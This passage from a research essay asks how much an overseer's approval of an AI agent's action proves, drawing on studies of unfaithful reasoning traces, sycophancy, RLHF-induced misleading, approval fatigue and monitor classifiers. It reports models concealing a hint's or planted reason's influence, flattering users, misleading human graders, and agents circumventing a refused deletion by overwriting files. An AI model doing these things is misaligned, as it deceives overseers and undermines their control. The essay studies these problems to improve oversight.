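*Lie to Me* (2026) adapts six of their hints. One is that a Stanford professor believes the wrong answer. Others present the wrong answer as the model's own earlier choice, always place it as option A, or include it in an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. All six hints for a question point to the same wrong answer, so differences between hints can't be due to some wrong answers being more tempting than others. The paper tests whether the model admits to following a hint, which may be a sensible thing to do when the hint is an expert's opinion.

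*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model's answer, checking both the model's reasoning trace and the answer that users normally see.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answers mentioned the hint in a third of these cases, and the thinking mentioned it in 88%. The thinking is therefore much more informative, but the 88% figure probably overstates this, because the researchers counted a mention whenever the text contained certain keywords. A model that wrote "the professor says C, but I should work this out myself" and then chose C would count as acknowledging the hint, even though it had denied being influenced.

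When a model doesn't mention a hint, its silence is also hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In one of its examples, the hinted model took an "electrical path" in the question to mean a physical path that people must keep clear, and this reading led to the hinted answer. The stated reasoning therefore helped produce the answer. In other cases, a hint may change the answer without working through the written reasoning, and the stated reasons then play no part in producing it.

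The distinction is useful but limited, because the model would probably not have read "path" so oddly without the hint. Its reasoning resembles a pretext, except that it helps cause the decision. A reader can follow every step without learning why the model took it. *Thought Branches* proposes tracing this influence by restarting a model at different points in its reasoning and seeing how the sentences that the hint encouraged change the final answers.

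Researchers can also plant a reason in a model's thinking. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence telling the model to leave something out of its answer and giving a justification, such as not mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The planted reasons affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them. This is stronger evidence than a model's failure to mention a hint, because the model could have repeated the reason from its own thinking.

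Models' reports about their own condition have a similar problem. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a tool that did nothing for the task but was presented to models as bringing relief, with phrases like "clears internal buffers". Models reported feeling better after using it. Gemini and Grok still did so when told to report only on the outcome of the task and ignore the soothing language. This resembles a medical placebo, and the researchers allow that the description might change how a model processes the task, but such a report is still no evidence that the work is going well.

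### Where a response to form could come from

A model might learn to respond to the form of a reason at two stages of training. Its training text contains many exchanges in which someone gives a reason and someone else agrees, so a model that predicts such text could learn that agreement follows reasons, whatever their content. This would be a statistical version of "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". The model could also learn the response later, if human graders, or models trained to imitate them, reward answers that look well reasoned. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* attributes this response to training that favours text resembling reasoning.

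No experiment found for this report tests either explanation on placebic reasons, but there is a good test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models at successive stages of training. Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then to produce replies that graders prefer.

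Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three ways. One was how often a model gave up a correct answer after a user objected. The models did this in 59% to 78% of cases when they had only learned to predict text, and in 43% to 68% when their training was complete. On the other two measures, agreement with users' opinions and flattering advice, sycophancy increased over the whole of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on graders' preferences. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

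This makes it unlikely that graders are the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models, but they may still contribute to it. Many of the example replies were written by larger models that had already been trained on preferences. In all three model families, the replies that graders preferred scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the replies they rejected.

Giving way to an objection differs from responding to an empty reason, and the overall rates combine objections ranging from a simple contradiction to one with a citation. But models from each stage of training are public, so a researcher could test for a presence effect by giving every version the same requests with no reason, an empty reason and a real one. An effect in the versions trained only to predict text would point to human writing as its source, while one that appeared only after training on preferences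 would more likely come from the graders.

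## The argument from the copying machine to the oversight of AI

A programmer working with an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on a computer) may approve dozens of its actions a day, some with a line of explanation attached. The copier experiment suggests a worry about those approvals:

1. People who receive cheap, routine requests respond to the form of a reason rather than its content.
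2. Much oversight of AI consists of cheap, routine requests.
3. AI systems can produce fluent reasons at almost no cost, and training on human approval favours reasons that win approval.
4. Model judges share people's weakness.
5. So an overseer's approval of an action is poor evidence that the reason given for it was sound.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on the same safeguard. The agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision.

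### Whether people respond to the form of a reason

The copier result for small favours is based on 30 people, and a much larger test of an empty reason found no such effect. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from three imaginary apps. Each request gave no reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), a real one, or one that also mentioned advertising. The table gives the share of people who allowed access.

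| App | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason | Reason mentioning ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 59.1% | 56.1% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| Local news | 84.5% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Ride sharing | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

The empty reason did slightly worse than no reason for all three apps, though not significantly. For the news app, the presence effect calculated from these figures is −4 points (90% interval about −8 to 0), and the content effect is +2 points (90% interval about −2 to +6). Both intervals fit within a margin of 10 points, so this experiment passes the equivalence test that the 1978 experiment failed.

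These people decided based on which app was asking. 43% refused the wallpaper app, which doesn't need a location, and 2% refused the ride-sharing app. Afterwards, only 32% could pick out the reason the ride-sharing app had given. They therefore behaved like the users of neither Library A nor Library B. The choices were hypothetical, but tapping a button in a survey is about as easy and routine as complying with a request can be, so the first premise should have held here.

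Other results are more favourable to the argument. According to Berke and Johnson, Tan and colleagues tested 772 smartphone users in 2014 and found that giving a reason raised approval whatever the reason was. Apple had only recently introduced such reasons on its phones, and users may since have learned to skip them. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people four requests each and found no significant difference in approval between a specific reason, such as scanning documents, and a vague one, "for the app to work correctly". The difference they estimated would raise a 64% chance of approval to about 66%. They had no group without a reason, so they measured only the effect of a reason's content, not the effect of giving one. The specific reason made people feel better informed, but so did a sentence pointing to a privacy policy they couldn't open.

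The evidence therefore supports a different first premise, that people often pay little attention to the reasons given for routine requests. Someone who ignores a reason isn't responding to its form either.

### Whether oversight is cheap and routine

Coding agents fit the second premise well. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command it ran and each file it changed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

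Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using these figures to argue for its own replacement for the prompts, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but they still approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on the permission system they used.

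One objection is that important oversight is nothing like this. An expert who reviews a system before its release may spend days on it, and even ordinary users examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. Similarly, people in the copying machine experiment were more sensitive to the content of a reason when the favour was big.

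The objection holds for plans and formal reviews, but approving a single action can take one click, like tapping "allow" on a phone, and have lasting consequences. Expertise also doesn't help a reviewer who isn't paying attention, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its effects.

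### Fluent reasons and training on approval

Strong evidence shows that AI systems can produce persuasive text cheaply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

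Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 12 when its length and speed were constrained. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

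This doesn't show that empty reasons work, because the claims had content. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include a claim that the listener cares about, or listeners may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only in the third case would listeners be responding to form rather than content. Evidence on tone also conflicts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) attributes part of one model's success to emphatic wording, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did.

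The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, much longer than people spend on a permission prompt, and the AI had instructions to persuade. Its effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but the fading doesn't protect an overseer, who approves the action on the spot.

The other half of the premise concerns training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, so a model could earn rewards by seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They reasoned that if training teaches a model to mislead, approval should rise more than correctness does, and people should accept wrong answers more often. They reported that this happened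 with questions about long texts and with programming problems.

A later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, undermines that evidence by identifying serious bugs in the training. For the programming problems, for example, the software truncated about 35% of the prompts before they reached the model. When the re-analysts corrected one of the experiments on long texts, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate. They repeated only that experiment, and they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

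Developers can weaken that incentive where answers can be checked. If a program has to pass tests, they can reward the agent for passing and ignore how convincing it sounds. But the tests don't check the agent's explanation of why it wrote the program that way. An agent trained like this could become very good at its job while its explanations stayed as unreliable as before.

### Whether model judges fail where people do

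Explanations made some model judges more lenient, though the explanations in those experiments had content. A lenient judge can still be a useful second check if its mistakes differ from people's. Suppose a human reviewer and a model judge each miss 10% of unsound requests. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of unsound requests get past both. If the judge instead misses half of the requests the human misses, 5% get past both.

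Model judges don't tire as people do. Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for its prompts, uses a classifier to approve or block each action. In the test with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

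In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks. They found considerable room for improvement from combining these with models' judgments, but the methods they tried captured little of it. People who received AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and simply combining the two sets of judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 points over the AI alone.

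A second model may be a less independent check than a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If all wrong answers were equally likely, two wrong models would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. A company that uses one of its models to check another should expect less protection than it would get if their errors were independent.

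### What an approval is worth

The conclusion can be true even if the first premise is false. An approval is weak evidence that a request was sound if the overseer's approval gap is narrow. Anthropic's figures give approval rates of 97% for ordinary prompts and 86.4% for dangerous ones, a gap of about 11 points. If 90% of requests are sound, the chance that an approved one is sound is:

(0.90 × 0.970) / (0.90 × 0.970 + 0.10 × 0.864) = 0.91

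The approval raises the chance from 90% to 91%. The calculation is rough, since the first rate comes from users and the second from testers. But it doesn't depend on whether the form of a reason swayed anyone, and people who pay no attention at all would produce the same result.

An attentive overseer's approval may also provide no information about the reason given. Most people who let the ride-sharing app use their location made a sensible decision, but most couldn't say what reason the app had given. Their approval was some evidence that the request was sensible, but almost no evidence that the explanation was true.

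### A request to delete files

Suppose an agent has the task of freeing 40 gigabytes on a research group's server so that the nightly backup can run. It asks permission to delete a folder of 340 files "because this is needed to complete the task".

The reviewer set the task, so she already knows why the agent is proposing to delete something. Taken literally, "needed" adds the claim that nothing else would free enough space. But she can't check this from the sentence, and if the agent attaches the same phrase to every step, it doesn't help her tell a necessary deletion from a careless one. The reason is placebic in practice, because she still doesn't know whose files they are, whether anyone uses them or whether she could get them back.

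A checkable reason would answer those questions: "A test run on 3 October created these files, no program in the project uses them, and last night's backup contains copies."

| Claim | How to check it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A test run created the files | Compare their dates and names with the log of the run | Somebody's original data |
| No program uses them | Search the project's code for the folder's name | Breaking a later analysis |
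| The backup contains copies | Compare the lists of files and restore one | Permanent loss |

Each claim is of little use until someone checks it. The third is the most useful, because if it is true, the reviewer can undo a mistake about the other two.

Real prompts often omit this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, in some cases by switching off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

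Sometimes no description of an action is enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed may lie outside the action. If the agent had emptied the backup an hour earlier, deleting the 340 files would destroy the only copies, but an accurate description of the deletion wouldn't mention the emptied backup.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
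|---|---|---|
| Judge the action before reading the reason | An extra step, and some actions make no sense without their purpose | Indirect |
| Require reasons that can be checked | Somebody or something has to check them | Some, for automated checks |
| Ask for the strongest reason against | More to read, and probably more refusals of sound requests | Mostly theoretical |
| Reserve attention for costly actions | Other actions go ahead without human review | Modelling and one company's data |

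If a reviewer records a verdict before seeing the reason, the reason can't influence that verdict, and she can still change her mind afterwards if the reason contains something new. Shi and colleagues found that assisted people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, which makes this order sensible but doesn't test it. The method suits requests that people can judge on sight, such as a wallpaper app asking for a location, but not requests such as deleting a folder with an obscure name.

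Checkable reasons would help most there, but only if they are actually verified. Elbitar and colleagues found that adding "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" raised the odds of approval by 43%, although users had no proof that it was true. Smith and Jain (2027) surveyed 323 app developers for *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*. Most supported requiring reasons, but some worried about dishonest ones and how Android would verify them. Software can do some of the checking. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented dangerous actions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody has shown that human reviewers would improve as much with the same facts.

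Asking for the strongest reason against an action borrows from debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge. In the example of the files, the second copy might point out that the folder contains the only results from a machine that has since broken. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that debate relies on correct arguments having a systematic advantage, but judges may instead assume the machine is right or favour what they already believe. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which is discouraging for debate, although the persuaders had no opponent to expose false claims.

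Reserving attention means showing people fewer requests and choosing them better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, using scored actions rather than human subjects, and finds that sending her every risky action can be less safe than sending her a selection. Anthropic's refusal rates suggest that the benefit could be real but small. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 she sees and 5% after that. If she sees all 500, she will probably stop fewer than one dangerous action on average. If a filter shows her only 50 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, she will stop between one and two on average. Even rested reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands, so the prompts also have to be worth reading.

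*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action. Another suggestion is to have people review plans instead of single steps, since users reject far more plans than steps, although a rejected plan may be unwelcome rather than dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When the AI system is the one complying

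The same worry applies when overseers give AI systems instructions and reasons. If a system complies equally often with empty and real reasons, its compliance is not evidence that it accepts the oversight as justified, even if it complies reliably. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against the same inference about people, since someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be acting from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

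Equal compliance isn't a fault in itself. An overseer who tells an agent to stop wants it to stop, whether or not she has time to explain. But it is dangerous to expect the agent to behave well in situations that her instructions don't cover.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* cites an experiment at a daycare centre where parents picked up their children late more often after the centre introduced a fine, apparently because they took the fine as a price for being late. Their earlier punctuality could have come from obligation or routine. Pure routine would have continued when the fine changed the reason for being punctual, so the increase in lateness showed that routine wasn't the whole explanation.

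The same approach could work with an agent. An overseer could tell it not to delete a folder "because the auditors need these files until Friday", then change the circumstances.

| Change | Guided by the reason | Deferring to the overseer | Following a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit has ended and the server is full | Asks whether the rule still applies | Keeps to the rule | Keeps to the rule |
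| The auditors need files in another folder too | Protects those files or asks | May delete them | May delete them |
| The instruction comes from an unknown web page | Checks whether the auditors need the files | Disregards it | Obeys it |

The three columns differ only in the changed cases. On an ordinary day all three agents leave the folder alone, and each could say that it agrees with the rule. An agent's response to a refusal is another test, because agents typically look for an alternative after an overseer denies a request. If an overseer refuses to let an agent delete the auditors' files and the agent overwrites them with blank ones instead, it has obeyed the refusal but ignored the reason for it.

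These tests would show whether an agent's behaviour follows the purpose of a rule, but not whether the agent finds the rule justified. A developer could train an agent to pass them, and the agent might then check whether a rule still applies merely out of habit. The overseer would therefore need to test the agent with reasons and circumstances that it hadn't met in training.
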